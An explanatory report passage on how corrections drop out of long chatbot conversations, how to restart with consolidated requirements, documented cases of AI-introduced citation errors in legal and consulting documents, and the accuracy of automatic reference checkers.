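Saved notes can go out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that revises ChatGPT's memories as circumstances change. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* summarizes OpenAI's own tests, in which ChatGPT's adherence to remembered preferences rose from 55.3 percent in 2025 to 71.3 percent in 2026, and its recall of facts from 67.9 to 82.8 percent. Even with these gains, a writer who relies on memory alone to enforce a ban on em dashes will still see it broken fairly often.

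Memory can also preserve an error. If the software saves the wrong opening year, 2019, before the writer corrects it, that year may appear in a new chat that contains none of the old drafts. Deleting the old chat may not remove the error, because both companies store saved memories separately from chats. Users can inspect and correct saved memories in the settings.

In both products, a project keeps related chats, files and instructions together. Claude loads only the relevant parts of a project's files into the context, so a request to "tighten the second paragraph" may not load a list of corrections kept in a file. Anthropic recommends keeping project instructions short and general, and putting instructions for a particular task in the chat itself.

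| Where the correction is | How it can drop out | What the writer can do |
|---|---|---|
| An early message | Truncation removes it | Repeat it with the next request |
| A message from before a compaction | The summary omits it | Ask what rules and corrections apply, and restore any that are missing |
| The middle of a long chat | The model makes little use of it | Repeat it with the next request |
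| Saved memory | The software does not select it, or changes it | Inspect the memory settings |
| A project file | The software does not load it | Paste it into the message |

Any of these failures can happen without a warning that identifies the missing correction. Even when Claude shows that it is compacting a chat, the writer still has to find out what the summary left out.

### Repeating the requirements

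Repeating the correction might remedy most of these losses. Laban and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in conversations where a user reveals a task piece by piece. In one, the user repeated all earlier pieces with every new one. In the other, the user waited until the end, then told the model its answers so far were wrong, listed all the requirements and asked it to try again. The table shows average scores on programming, database queries, math and choosing software commands.

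| How the model received the task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| In one message, as originally worded | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| In one message, as a list of pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Piece by piece | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Piece by piece, repeating earlier pieces every time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Piece by piece, with a final recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Both methods helped, but neither brought the scores back to the level of a single message. The recap recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss (17.5 of 33.9 points). The paper reports that constant repetition recovered 15 to 20 percent of the loss, but the figures in its table work out to 18 percent for GPT-4o and 31 percent for GPT-4o mini.

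Part of the recap's advantage may come from the study's design, because the recap gave the model an extra attempt and the team counted the best attempt in each conversation. Laban and colleagues also consider the recap unrealistic, because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. This problem matters less for an article, since the writer can include a recap whenever they ask for a complete new version.

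A general warning achieved much less. The team added a sentence to GPT-4o's system prompt saying that the user might not provide everything at once and that the model could ask for clarification. The average score rose from 59.1 to 60.2, although one task gained almost 7 points and another lost 6. The warning contained none of the requirements. Likewise, a writer who adds "remember my earlier corrections" to a message doesn't repeat any of those corrections, whereas adding "the scheme opened in 2021" puts the fact next to the request.

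Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may need fewer reminders. But restating the requirements also helped GPT-5.5 in the database test by Tack and colleagues.

### Consolidating the requirements in a new chat

Although the recap and the single message with a list gave the models the same requirements, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with the recap, and GPT-4o mini scored 18 points lower. The main difference is that the recap came after a whole conversation, which was still in the model's context and included its own wrong answers.

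A smaller test, with 31 complex tasks, suggests that partial consolidation does not solve the problem. The team divided each task into one to eight messages. For GPT-4o, the gap between good and bad runs was 19 points with one message, 49 with two and 71 with eight. GPT-4o mini also became much less reliable with two messages. Splitting simpler tasks in two might reduce reliability less.

Laban and colleagues therefore offer users two pieces of advice. If a conversation has gone wrong, starting a new one with the same information is often better than persisting. Before trying again, the user should also combine the requirements into a single instruction, which the chatbot can help to write. The researchers call both measures cumbersome workarounds and want developers to make them unnecessary.

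A reminder adds a correct sentence to the old conversation about the bicycle article but leaves the faulty drafts in place. In a new chat, the writer can paste in only the corrected version, so the model has no faulty draft or wrong opening year to copy.

A chatbot writing the consolidated instruction works much as it does in compaction and can leave out the same details, but the writer can read the result before using it. Digital Today recommends asking for a summary and an opening message for a new chat, but notes that some of the subtler context may disappear. The writer should copy the article's text in full, never a summary of it, and use the chatbot's summary only to look for forgotten rules.

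A new chat can also draw on the old one. In Claude, the writer can switch off "Memory" in the "+" menu before sending the first message, which also prevents searches of past chats. ChatGPT's temporary chats have an "Unpersonalized" option that leaves out both memories and custom instructions, so any saved style rules have to go into the message. Starting a new chat within the same ChatGPT project is riskier because it can refer to other conversations in the project, which may include the faulty drafts.

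### How much of the conversation a model needs

Starting again would do more harm than good if the model needed its old replies to work well. Huang and colleagues tested whether models need them, using logged conversations between people and chatbots. Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered each message with the full history and with several shortened versions of it. GPT-5 judged which answer was better, and it agreed with human judges at least 90 percent of the time.

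| What the model received besides the new message | Quality of the answer compared with full history |
|---|---|
| The user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often as good or better |
| Only the previous message and reply | Often about as good |
| Only the user's messages | Somewhat worse |
| Nothing | Much worse |

The summaries and the single previous exchange used about an eighth of the context. Answers were also about 25 percent shorter with summaries, because the models repeated less of their earlier text.

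One reason is that people often ask for something new. About 36 percent of the later messages made sense without the preceding conversation, and many others referred only to the latest exchange. Requests to revise an article depend more on earlier text. A model couldn't edit the bicycle article from a one-sentence summary, because editing requires the exact wording.

Restarting with only the latest exchange would give the model the newest draft but not the reasons behind it. If the correction to 2021 came five messages earlier, the draft would contain the right year but no sign that the writer had checked it. The model might then change the year back to match the leftover phrase "fifth birthday". A safe restart therefore needs a short list of the settled facts alongside the latest text.

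### Finding the point where it went wrong

Starting again can also throw away too much. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) compared a complete restart with finding and repairing the faulty step. Most of the tests used a game of twenty questions, in which a model asks yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden animal, food, object or place. If the model misreads an answer, it may rule out the correct item and make a wrong guess several questions later. The wrong guess shows that the model made a mistake, but not where.

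Their method, Loci, considers each remaining possibility and works out which earlier steps would have to be wrong if it were true. It gives every candidate *x* a probability *b*(*x*), which is lower the more steps the candidate contradicts. The score of step *i* is then

*cᵢ* = the sum of *b*(*x*) over all candidates that step *i* ruled out.

Suppose the probabilities are 50 percent for a penguin, 30 percent for an ostrich and 20 percent for a bat. If the model has noted "it can fly", that step rules out the penguin and the ostrich, so it scores 80 percent and is probably the mistake. Loci deletes a step with a high score, asks the user about one with a middling score, and otherwise leaves the record unchanged.

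The table shows the average number of further exchanges before the model reached the right answer. The last column comes from a separate test with requests such as finding a cheap hotel in the east of a city.

| Method | Game with planted errors | Game with the model's own errors | Hotel and similar requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start again from nothing | 63.8 | 41.8 | 3.2 |
| Check each step with the user, latest first | 13.8 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
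| Loci | 10.0 | 8.1 | 2.6 |

In the game, a restart set the model back badly because it discarded everything except the fact that the last guess was wrong. The model had to repeat its questions and could misread the answers again. With hotel requests, the user could quickly restate what they wanted, and a restart worked better than checking the steps one by one. This fits the advice to consolidate before starting again. A new chat that begins with the approved text keeps the work already done, whereas one that begins with only the original request for a bicycle article could produce another wrong year and another invented reference.

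Llama 3.1 8B, the model that had played the game, was poor at identifying its own mistakes. Recovery with Loci took 41 percent fewer exchanges than when the model ranked its own steps by how likely they were to be wrong. Morosini and colleagues suggest that the misreadings that caused the failure may also mislead the model when it looks for the cause. They also cite research in which models could often correct an error once told where it was.

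Loci needs a complete list of possible answers and a user whose goal does not change, so it cannot be applied directly to an article. The experiments also used small models. But a writer who has kept each version can locate an error by hand. The third version of the bicycle article has 2021 and the fourth has 2019, so the chatbot introduced the error while handling the request about em dashes. The writer can then restore the second paragraph from the third version, or return to that version if the fourth has many other problems.

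### Models that delete outdated material

Future chatbots may do some of this cleaning themselves. Deng and colleagues taught two open models, LongCat and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6, to edit their own context while they work. The software divides the context into numbered blocks, and the model can write commands to drop a block, replace its text or add a note. The software carries out the commands before the next step. The model can thus remove an obsolete file from its context or shorten a long error report to one line.

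The difficulty is knowing what is safe to remove. To create training examples, the team had a larger model read recordings of complete programming sessions. The model could mark a block as finished only if it identified the event that made the block unnecessary, such as the arrival of newer information that replaced it. A program then checked whether distinctive details from the block, such as file names or line numbers, appeared again later. If they did, the block had to stay until after that point.

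On four sets of programming tasks, LongCat's average success rate rose from 48.3 percent with ordinary compaction to 53.9 percent, and it used 36 percent fewer tokens. Qwen's rose from 52.4 to 56.9 percent. A version of LongCat that learned to make the same edits through ordinary tool calls reached only 47.3 percent, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. With the smallest context limit, 48,000 tokens, LongCat completed 30.3 percent of the command-line tasks, compared with 20.2 percent under compaction.

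The same idea could remove an old opening year once the writer has corrected it. But the method can currently delete only material such as tool results, the task description and notes. It cannot delete the model's own earlier turns, which contain the faulty drafts in a chat about an article. Because the system can edit the user's task description, a bad edit could also remove a correction instead of the error. In a sample of 40 training sessions, 37.5 percent contained at least one flawed edit, although simpler ways of preparing the examples did much worse. Until chatbots can do this reliably, the writer has to decide what to carry over.

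### A worked restart

The writer of the bicycle article still wants a paragraph about winter opening hours, and the chatbot's first attempt had two em dashes. The writer prepares a new chat instead of complaining about them in the old one.

The writer begins with the fourth version, which has no em dashes, and compares it with the list of earlier corrections. The writer changes the opening year back to 2021 by hand and corrects the scheme's "fifth birthday in 2024" to its third. The writer also confirms that nine references remain, that each exists and supports its sentence, and that the citation numbers in the text match the reference list. The writer then saves this as the approved text in a file outside the chatbot, where no compaction or full rewrite can change it.

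The writer then opens a new chat with memory switched off and sends a single message:

> Below are an approved article about a city's bicycle-hire scheme, its nine verified references, and the city's notice about winter opening hours.
>
> [Full text of the article]
>
> [References 1 to 9]
>
> [Text of the city's notice]
>
> Settled facts:
> - The scheme opened in 2021.
> - Reference 4 is a report, correctly dated 2019.
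>
> Rules:
> - Use commas or separate sentences instead of em dashes.
> - Take facts only from the article and the notice. Write "source needed" if a fact is missing.
>
> Write one paragraph of about 80 words on winter opening hours, to follow the paragraph on prices. Return only the new paragraph.

The list gives the right opening year but omits the wrong one and the title of the invented reference, because repeating either would put the error back into a context that is now free of it. The year 2019 has to appear because it is the correct date for reference 4, so the message explains what the year refers to. The ban on em dashes also includes an alternative for the model to use.

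The writer includes the article and references so that the new paragraph fits the rest and doesn't repeat it. The model returns only that paragraph, so it can't damage the others. The writer then checks the opening hours against the city's notice, searches for em dashes and pastes the paragraph into the saved file.

If the paragraph is nearly right, the writer can reasonably send one more message in the same chat or fix it by hand. For a different task, such as a new introduction, the writer can reuse the same message in another new chat, with the updated article and a new final request. The writer adds any correction made in the meantime to the saved text, and also to the list of settled facts if a later revision might undo it.

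## Professional documents in which errors survived

Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit of fabricated references, once submitted a false reference himself. He told 林 that he had used an AI chat tool to polish a commentary for a journal. He knew from his own research that chatbots invent references, so he checked every citation, and the commentary went through several rounds of revision and self-checking. Then a journal editor questioned one reference. The tool had added it, and the work did not exist.

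Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, adds that Topaz routinely used AI tools to polish the grammar and formatting of his papers, and that the journal questioned him a few weeks after he submitted this one. According to MedPage Today (2026), the editorial staff told him that the citation did not lead to a source.

Polishing does not require new references, so the false entry would have stood out if the lists from before and after had been compared. But neither 林 nor Bove makes clear when Topaz last checked. If it was before the tool added the entry, his check was sound but too early, and a later one would have solved the problem. If it was afterwards, he overlooked the entry and needed to check more carefully.

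In the experiments in earlier sections, researchers could follow a text from version to version. Outsiders usually see only the last version of a published document and depend on what the people involved say about the earlier ones.

### Errors that came in with the formatting

One of the best-documented cases comes from a lawsuit against a chatbot's maker. Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic, and Olivia Chen, a data scientist at the company, gave expert testimony about the margin of error in a sample. Her written statement cited a real article under the wrong title and with the wrong authors. One of Anthropic's lawyers, from the firm Latham & Watkins, explained the mistake under penalty of perjury. Dukanovic (2025), in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*, describes these steps:

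1. A colleague searched Google for further support for Chen's testimony and found a suitable article.
2. Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation.
3. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors.
4. The legal team opened the link, confirmed that the article supported Chen's statement, and corrected the volume and page numbers. Nobody noticed the title or the authors.

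The cited article was "Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events", by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke. The citation gave its title as "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data" and named Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel as its authors. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reproduces the citation in *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (2025).

Dukanovic does not say whether Claude opened the link. The web address contains the year and the journal's identification number, but neither author's name nor any word of the title. Claude got the year and journal right, which it could have done from the address alone, but it got the title and authors wrong. The lawyers also had to correct the volume and page numbers. This suggests that Claude never read the page and generated the missing details, much as a chatbot without a search tool would.

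The same formatting work produced two smaller errors, which the team also missed. It changed the title of one source, and it changed the company name "Windward Environmental" to "Lower Windward Environmental".

At a hearing in May 2025, the publishers' lawyer said the citation might be an AI invention. The judge, Susan van Keulen, called this "a very serious and grave issue", as Fortune (2025) reported. She later struck part of Chen's statement from the record, according to Libertarian Guide's *Judge Strikes Part of Anthropic (Claude.AI) Expert's Declaration*. The cited article existed and supported the claim, so the citation was faulty rather than fabricated. The reviewers had read the source but missed an error they could have found by comparing two lines of text.

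The consulting firm Deloitte had a similar problem on a larger scale. In December 2024, the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm to review a system used in welfare compliance. Deloitte's report came out in July 2025. In August, a journalist sent the department a welfare academic's list of errors, which the department later released with its letters to the firm. The report attributed two nonexistent books to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford and cited one of them on five pages. Crawford had written a real book, *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*, and blog posts with titles similar to those of the nonexistent books. The report also cited a real article by another academic under the wrong title.

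The academic, Christopher Rudge of the University of Sydney, became suspicious because he had never heard of one of the books and its title lay outside Crawford's field, according to Fortune (2025). A reader without his knowledge of the subject would have had to search for each title.

A document that Deloitte produced for Australia's employment department contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, according to Newsday (2025). Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarize a court case "for formatting purposes", and accepted that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed to the use of AI tools for analyzing computer code, and complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the errors. It asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587. Newsday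 also reported that Deloitte agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee.

When a chatbot writes a summary or "completes" a citation, it generates new text. Topaz, Dukanovic and Deloitte all used AI for tasks that seemed to concern only form, but the tools also supplied facts. Chen and colleagues found the same risk when they tested requests that concerned only layout or style. If a writer gives a chatbot a link and asks it to format a reference, it is safest to assume that every detail in the reply is new and needs checking against the source. Pasting in the title, authors and page numbers from the source leaves fewer details for the chatbot to make up.

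### A brief that nobody read after the last revision

The California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land* (2025) describes a longer chain of revisions. Amir Mostafavi, a lawyer appealing a decision in an employment dispute, wrote the first drafts of his briefs himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and then ran the results through other AI platforms to check for errors. He filed the briefs without reading the enhanced versions.

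The opening brief contained 23 quotations from court decisions, of which 21 were fabricated. Most of the cases existed, so a search for their names would have found them. For example, the brief quoted a 1989 decision, *Heckert v. MacDonald*, on "frivolous litigation tactics". The decision concerns who should pay a couple's lawyers in a dispute with their real estate broker, and does not contain the words "frivolous" or "tactics". To find such an error, a lawyer has to open the decision and search for the quoted words.

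The judges discovered the fabrications themselves. The opposing lawyers apparently learned of them only when the court demanded an explanation, which is one reason it awarded them no money. Mostafavi said he had not known that AI could invent legal sources, and offered to file corrected briefs. The court refused, ordered him to pay $10,000 and sent its opinion to the State Bar.

In *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, Mixon, a managing attorney at the same court, concludes that AI cannot verify AI and writes that the four programs Mostafavi used "amplified each other's fabrications". They may have, but Mostafavi attributed the false material to his reliance on tools such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without establishing which of them invented which quotation. The later programs may have missed ChatGPT's errors or added some of their own. The case shows that nearly every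 quotation in a text can be false even after the text has been run through several chatbots, though one case cannot show that AI never catches such errors.

If a program returns a revised text instead of a list of problems, the check is itself another revision.

Mostafavi had presumably read his own drafts, but doing so could not catch quotations added later. Topaz may have had the same problem, although he did far more checking.

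### A corrected report with new errors

Deloitte sent the Australian government a corrected version of its report on September 26, 2025. In a letter that day, the firm said its chief risk officer had directed a comprehensive review. Deloitte had corrected the footnotes and reference list, rewritten the faulty summary of the court case, and made "grammatical and structural edits" to the text. It maintained that none of these changes affected the findings.

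Deloitte made grammatical and structural edits beyond those needed to fix the false citations, and each one was another passage to check. However, it sent the department a marked-up copy of its revisions. A marked-up copy shows where a reference has changed, but not whether the new source supports the sentence.

Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte AI Scandal* in October that the corrected version of Deloitte's report contained new citation errors. Two academics questioned whether their work was relevant to the passages that now cited it. They also raised the concern that Deloitte had merely replaced nonexistent works with real ones that had little or nothing to do with welfare compliance.

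Rudge told NDTV that Deloitte had replaced single false references with as many as seven or eight new ones. He took this to mean that the original claims had never been based on any particular source. Deloitte may have had other reasons to cite several works. But someone who writes a claim first and looks for support only when a reference proves false is likely to accept a source that merely deals with a similar subject.

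If the academics are right, the correction replaced some fabricated citations with faulty ones, which a title search does not reveal. Replacing a false reference is therefore risky even when a person does it.

None of these accounts shows that AI caused the errors in the second version. People may have made them without AI, so the case is not evidence that a chatbot brought back a corrected error.

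### Cases in which the cause is uncertain

In June 2026, GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, criticized a report on AI in business that the consulting firm KPMG had published in October 2025. Page (2026), in *KPMG's AI report becomes an accidental demo of AI hallucinations*, writes that GPTZero found only five of the 45 citations pointed correctly to their source. The others were garbled, misleading, partly fabricated or too vague to verify. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* reported that 40 of the 45 titles were fake. This is a stronger claim, since a garbled title may still belong to a real work.

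The errors went beyond the references. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, KPMG made false claims about AI use at the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London. The *Financial Times* verified the errors, and all four organizations disputed the claims.

The evidence that AI caused the errors in the KPMG report is weaker. According to TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI*, GPTZero's researchers argued that a person would not consistently paraphrase titles, mistake topics for authors and repeat information. The inference is plausible, but GPTZero sells AI detection. The Decoder suspects careless use of AI search, in which case the errors would date from the research stage. They would look the same in the finished document if a chatbot had instead garbled correct references during formatting, as in the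 Concord lawsuit.

In May 2026, the *New York Times* found more than half a dozen misattributed or invented quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about truth and AI by the filmmaker Steven Rosenbaum. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa wrote the foreword. Bove reports that Rosenbaum had disclosed his use of AI tools in the acknowledgments. He admitted the errors and called the episode a warning about "AI-assisted research and verification". It is unclear from his statement whether a tool invented the quotations at the start or altered real ones later.

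Government documents have contained such errors too. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, collects five cases from official or quasi-official publications. TechRadar also mentions the "garbled or fabricated" footnotes in a 2025 report from a US presidential commission, Make America Healthy Again.

Sometimes it is clear that a writer used AI but not at what stage. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court held the lawyer Stephen Aarons in contempt and fined him $5,000 for a brief in a murder appeal. Scarcella (2026), in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, reports that the brief contained false testimony from witnesses who did not exist. Aarons said he had prepared it with help from ChatGPT. The errors concerned the evidence in his client's own trial, so he needed to compare the brief with the trial record, because a search for case names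 would not have revealed them.

In other cases, it is unclear whether anyone used AI. On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the defense brief cited two fictitious cases. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that the lawyer admitted she had not checked the brief well enough and could not explain the citations, but denied using generative AI to write that part. The court did not determine where the citations came from, but it removed them and the arguments attached to them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel.

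The research firm Axis Intelligence nevertheless included the case in its tracker of AI incidents and listed "generative artificial intelligence" as the system involved. The firm's own rules exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin. The entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial, but in effect it miscited the case by attributing the false citations to AI.

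A denial does not prove that AI wasn't used, as Newsroom America points out. In another case, Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the court described a divorce brief by the lawyer Greg Lake as "potentially AI-generated". The court suspended Lake in April after he admitted using AI.

Retelling can exaggerate such cases. In an article on Lake's suspension, Jimenez first calls 57 of the brief's 63 citations AI-fabricated, but then describes the 57 as defective and only four of them as entirely fabricated cases. Writers citing an incident should look for the court's opinion or another original document, and count only what it establishes.

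### What a case can prove

The Concord case proves that Claude can return a wrong title when a lawyer gives it a correct link, and that a team of reviewers can then miss the error. It doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many other citations lawyers have formatted with Claude without a problem.

Collecting more cases does not show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors. Bove cites a catalog by the legal analyst Damien Charlotin, which had reached 1,459 court decisions involving false AI-generated material by May 2026. New cases had risen from two or three a month to around five a day, roughly a sixtyfold increase. During that time, more lawyers may have started using chatbots, and courts and opposing lawyers may have become more alert to false citations, so the number of cases could have risen even if the error rate per document fell. To calculate a rate, researchers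 would need to know how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, including those in which nobody found an error.

The cases also differ in how well they establish the cause of an error and the stage at which it entered the text.

| Case | Evidence that AI was involved | When the error entered |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz's commentary | His own account | During polishing, but the version is unclear |
| Concord citation | A lawyer's sworn statement | When Claude formatted the citation |
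| Deloitte, first version | The firm's letter to the government | Probably during work on citations and a summary |
| Deloitte, corrected version | None for the new errors | During the correction |
| Mostafavi's briefs | His admission to the court | After he wrote the first drafts |
| KPMG report | GPTZero's inference from the errors | Unknown |
| *State v. Smith* | None, and the lawyer denied it | Unknown |

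Most of these cases involve false citations and quotations, partly because outsiders can check them. If the published bicycle article gave 2019 as the opening year, a reader who knew better would probably take it for an ordinary mistake. Nobody outside the conversation could tell that the writer had corrected the year and that the error had returned in a later version. Published cases therefore probably miss many of the regressions that the experiments measure.

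The cases above show that false material can survive expert review, but none shows a chatbot restoring an error after a user corrected it. There are few well-documented examples of that failure, and the evidence for it comes mainly from experiments and from logged conversations such as those Huang and colleagues studied.

The missing evidence may exist in private records, since Dukanovic states that Latham & Watkins and Anthropic preserved all information related to Chen's declaration. The sworn statement describes the request to Claude but does not reproduce the conversation.

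A useful record of a returning error would need the dated versions of the text, the full conversation and the name of the model. It would show the error, the user's correction, a version with the correction and a later one without it. Writers can also use these files to investigate their own mistakes. With them, Topaz could find the first version with the false reference and see whether his last check came before or after it.

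## Checking the text after the last revision

A check covers only the version that the writer read, so the final check has to come after the last revision.

Suppose the bicycle article has 1,280 words with the paragraph on winter opening hours, and the editor has room for 1,200. The writer has checked every sentence of the saved text, so it is the last verified version. The writer pastes it into a new chat, asks for 80 words of cuts, and gets back a complete article of the right length.

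### The procedure

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop using the chatbot on the text | Errors that a late "polish" would add | Everything already in the text |
| 2. Compare the text with the last verified version, word by word | Changes nobody requested, and lost corrections | Errors in the verified version, and sentences that another change has made wrong |
| 3. Go through the list of corrections | Old errors that have returned | Errors nobody has noticed yet |
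| 4. Search for the title of each reference | Works that do not exist | Real works with wrong details |
| 5. Compare the details of each reference with the source | Wrong authors, years and DOIs | Real works that do not support the sentence |
| 6. Find the passage that supports each sentence | Claims the source does not make | Errors in the source itself |
| 7. Search the source for the words of each quotation | Invented or altered wording | Accurate quotations taken out of context |

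From this point on, the writer types every change, even for small jobs. Topaz was polishing his prose and Dukanovic was formatting a citation when their tools supplied false details. The chatbot can still list possible problems, as long as it doesn't return a new text.

Most word processors can compare two versions of a file. A simple comparison program finds the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both versions, and marks everything else as deleted or added. If a paragraph has moved, the program may mark it as one long deletion and one long addition, which hides any small change inside it. The writer can avoid this by first moving the paragraph to its new position in a copy of the old version, then comparing that copy with the new version.

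In the bicycle article, the program marks sixteen changes. Fourteen cut unneeded words. The fifteenth shortens "Trips rose by 12 percent in the second year" to "Trips rose by 12 percent a year", which changes the claim, since growth of 12 percent a year would come to 57 percent over four years. The sixteenth alters a quotation from the scheme's manager, from "We did not plan for snow" to "We never planned for snow." Nobody asked the chatbot for either of these last two changes, and the writer restores the original wording by hand.

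The sentence about trips would have passed the next three steps. It contains none of the errors on the list of corrections, and its reference gives the correct details of a real report. The writer would have caught the error in step 6, but only by rereading the report.

Going through the list of corrections, from the opening year to the ban on em dashes, takes a minute or two. It also guards against a mistake in step 2, such as comparing the text with a version that already had the wrong year.

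### Checking references and quotations

If neither a reference nor the sentence it supports has changed since the last verified version, the earlier check still holds. Without a verified version, the writer has to check every reference. A sample is not enough, because an article may contain only a few invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found this in most of the affected papers in the proceedings of computational linguistics conferences. If one of a paper's 50 references is invented, a writer who checks five at random has a one in ten chance of finding it.

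A working DOI may still lead to an unrelated article, as many did in the Deakin study. *MuninAI* (2026) cites a test of 931 papers in which the DOI was consistently the least accurate part of a reference. The writer has to open the link and compare the article's title and authors with the entry in the reference list.

Checking the author names matters because some false references mix real and invented details. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) reports a check of 9,012 references in survey papers on language models, which found 13 fabricated ones. Nine of these combined the subject of a real work with invented authors and an altered title or venue, and two of the nine had the real work's correct identifier. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine.

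Step 6 takes longest, and software helps least with it. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a guide for people who assess dissertations, recommends automating the checks on links, titles, authors and database records, but warns that current tools are unreliable for judging whether a real reference supports the claim.

Quotations need the same two checks, first of the words and then of the meaning. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations in a brief but left the false statements of law in place. A search for quoted words would have missed the errors in the new version. If a quotation is invented, the writer should delete the claim along with it, unless another source supports the claim.

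### What automatic reference checkers do

An automatic checker can do part of steps 4 and 5. It splits the reference list into titles, authors and years, searches for each work in databases such as Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and flags entries that do not match. The program tested in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) scores each match and labels the entry "verified" at 80 or more, "partial" at 60 to 79 and "likely hallucinated" below 60. An invented title that closely resembles a real one can still score well.

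In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five free tools on 104 references that they had checked by hand. Of these, 33 had problems, ranging from wrong DOIs to works they could not verify.

| Tool | Problems caught (of 33) | Good references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
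| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The tools that missed few bad references also flagged about half of the good ones. The test included only three documents, so the exact figures may not apply to other reference lists.

Many false flags occur because the checker misreads the file. İlter's first audit failed to trace 17 percent of the citations in 50 papers. The program had read the references from PDFs and, among other mistakes, had treated neighboring text as part of a DOI. When İlter repeated the audit with the papers' source files, none of the 939 suspicious citations turned out to be fabricated. Giving a checker the reference list as text is therefore safer than giving it a PDF.

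Clean test data can also make a checker look better than it is. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on two sets of references. In the first, it wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real references, which came from official database records. In the second, collected from actual manuscripts and scholarly records, it wrongly flagged 1,379 of 2,889 real references, or 48 percent. GPTZero, a commercial checker, wrongly flagged 17 percent of the real references in the first set and 47 percent in the second. The team's own tool wrongly flagged 5 percent of the real references in the second set and caught 95 percent of the false ones.

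Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) investigated the causes of such errors in *HALLMARK*, using 2,526 references with 14 kinds of defect. Titles that differed from a real one by a word or two, and author lists swapped between papers, were the hardest for almost every language model to detect. When GPT-5.1 could search databases, it caught more false references but wrongly flagged 48 percent of the real ones, because it tended to flag a work as soon as one database did not list it. A tool that flags a work only if several databases lack it avoids some of these mistakes.

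Without a search tool, GPT-5.1 also wrongly flagged 41 percent of real papers from 2021 to 2023 and 76 percent of those from 2024 and 2025, many of which it could not have seen in training. A checker that relies on scholarly databases would have a similar problem with the bicycle article. It would probably flag most of the list, because those databases seldom include city reports.

Published error rates can also go out of date, even when the model's name stays the same. In this test, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7 percent of real references in May 2026 and 15 percent in September.

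### Why a flag needs a human look

The following example is illustrative. A list has 50 references, one of which is fabricated. A checker catches 95 percent of fabricated references and wrongly flags 2 percent of real ones. On average it will flag

1 × 0.95 = 0.95 fabricated references and 49 × 0.02 = 0.98 real ones.

Just over half of its flags are false, even though it is right about 98 percent of the real references, because the list contains so many more of them. In general, if *p* is the share of references that are fabricated, *d* the share of those that the checker catches and *f* the share of real references that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is

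*p* × *d* ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

If the list contained five fabricated references instead of one, 84 percent of the flags would be right. A flag is therefore more likely to be right in a list that a chatbot produced from memory than in one that the writer compiled from real sources.

In the example, only about one in a thousand of the references that the checker does not flag is fabricated, so the writer could reasonably skip searching for their titles but would still have to check whether the references support the text.

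Few real checkers have a false-flag rate as low as 2 percent. The next table applies measured rates to the same list of 50 references, one of which is fabricated.

| Checker | Share of false references caught | Share of real references wrongly flagged | Expected false flags in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | 95% | 2% | 1.0 |
| Two-stage checker by Kim and colleagues | 99% | 3.7% | 1.8 |
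| Checker by Shi and colleagues | 95% | 5.2% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no search | 48% | 5.0% | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no search | 92% | 16% | 7.9 |
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% | 24.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no search | 91% | 70% | 34.4 |

The two best results come from teams that tested their own tools, and Kim and colleagues caution that they developed part of their tool alongside the test. The tests also use different definitions of a false reference. In their own audit, RefChecker's developers counted only nonexistent works and substantially wrong author lists (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*). Badalova and Mayr also counted wrong DOIs and venues. The table therefore shows how much work a flag can cause, but it is a poor basis for ranking the tools.

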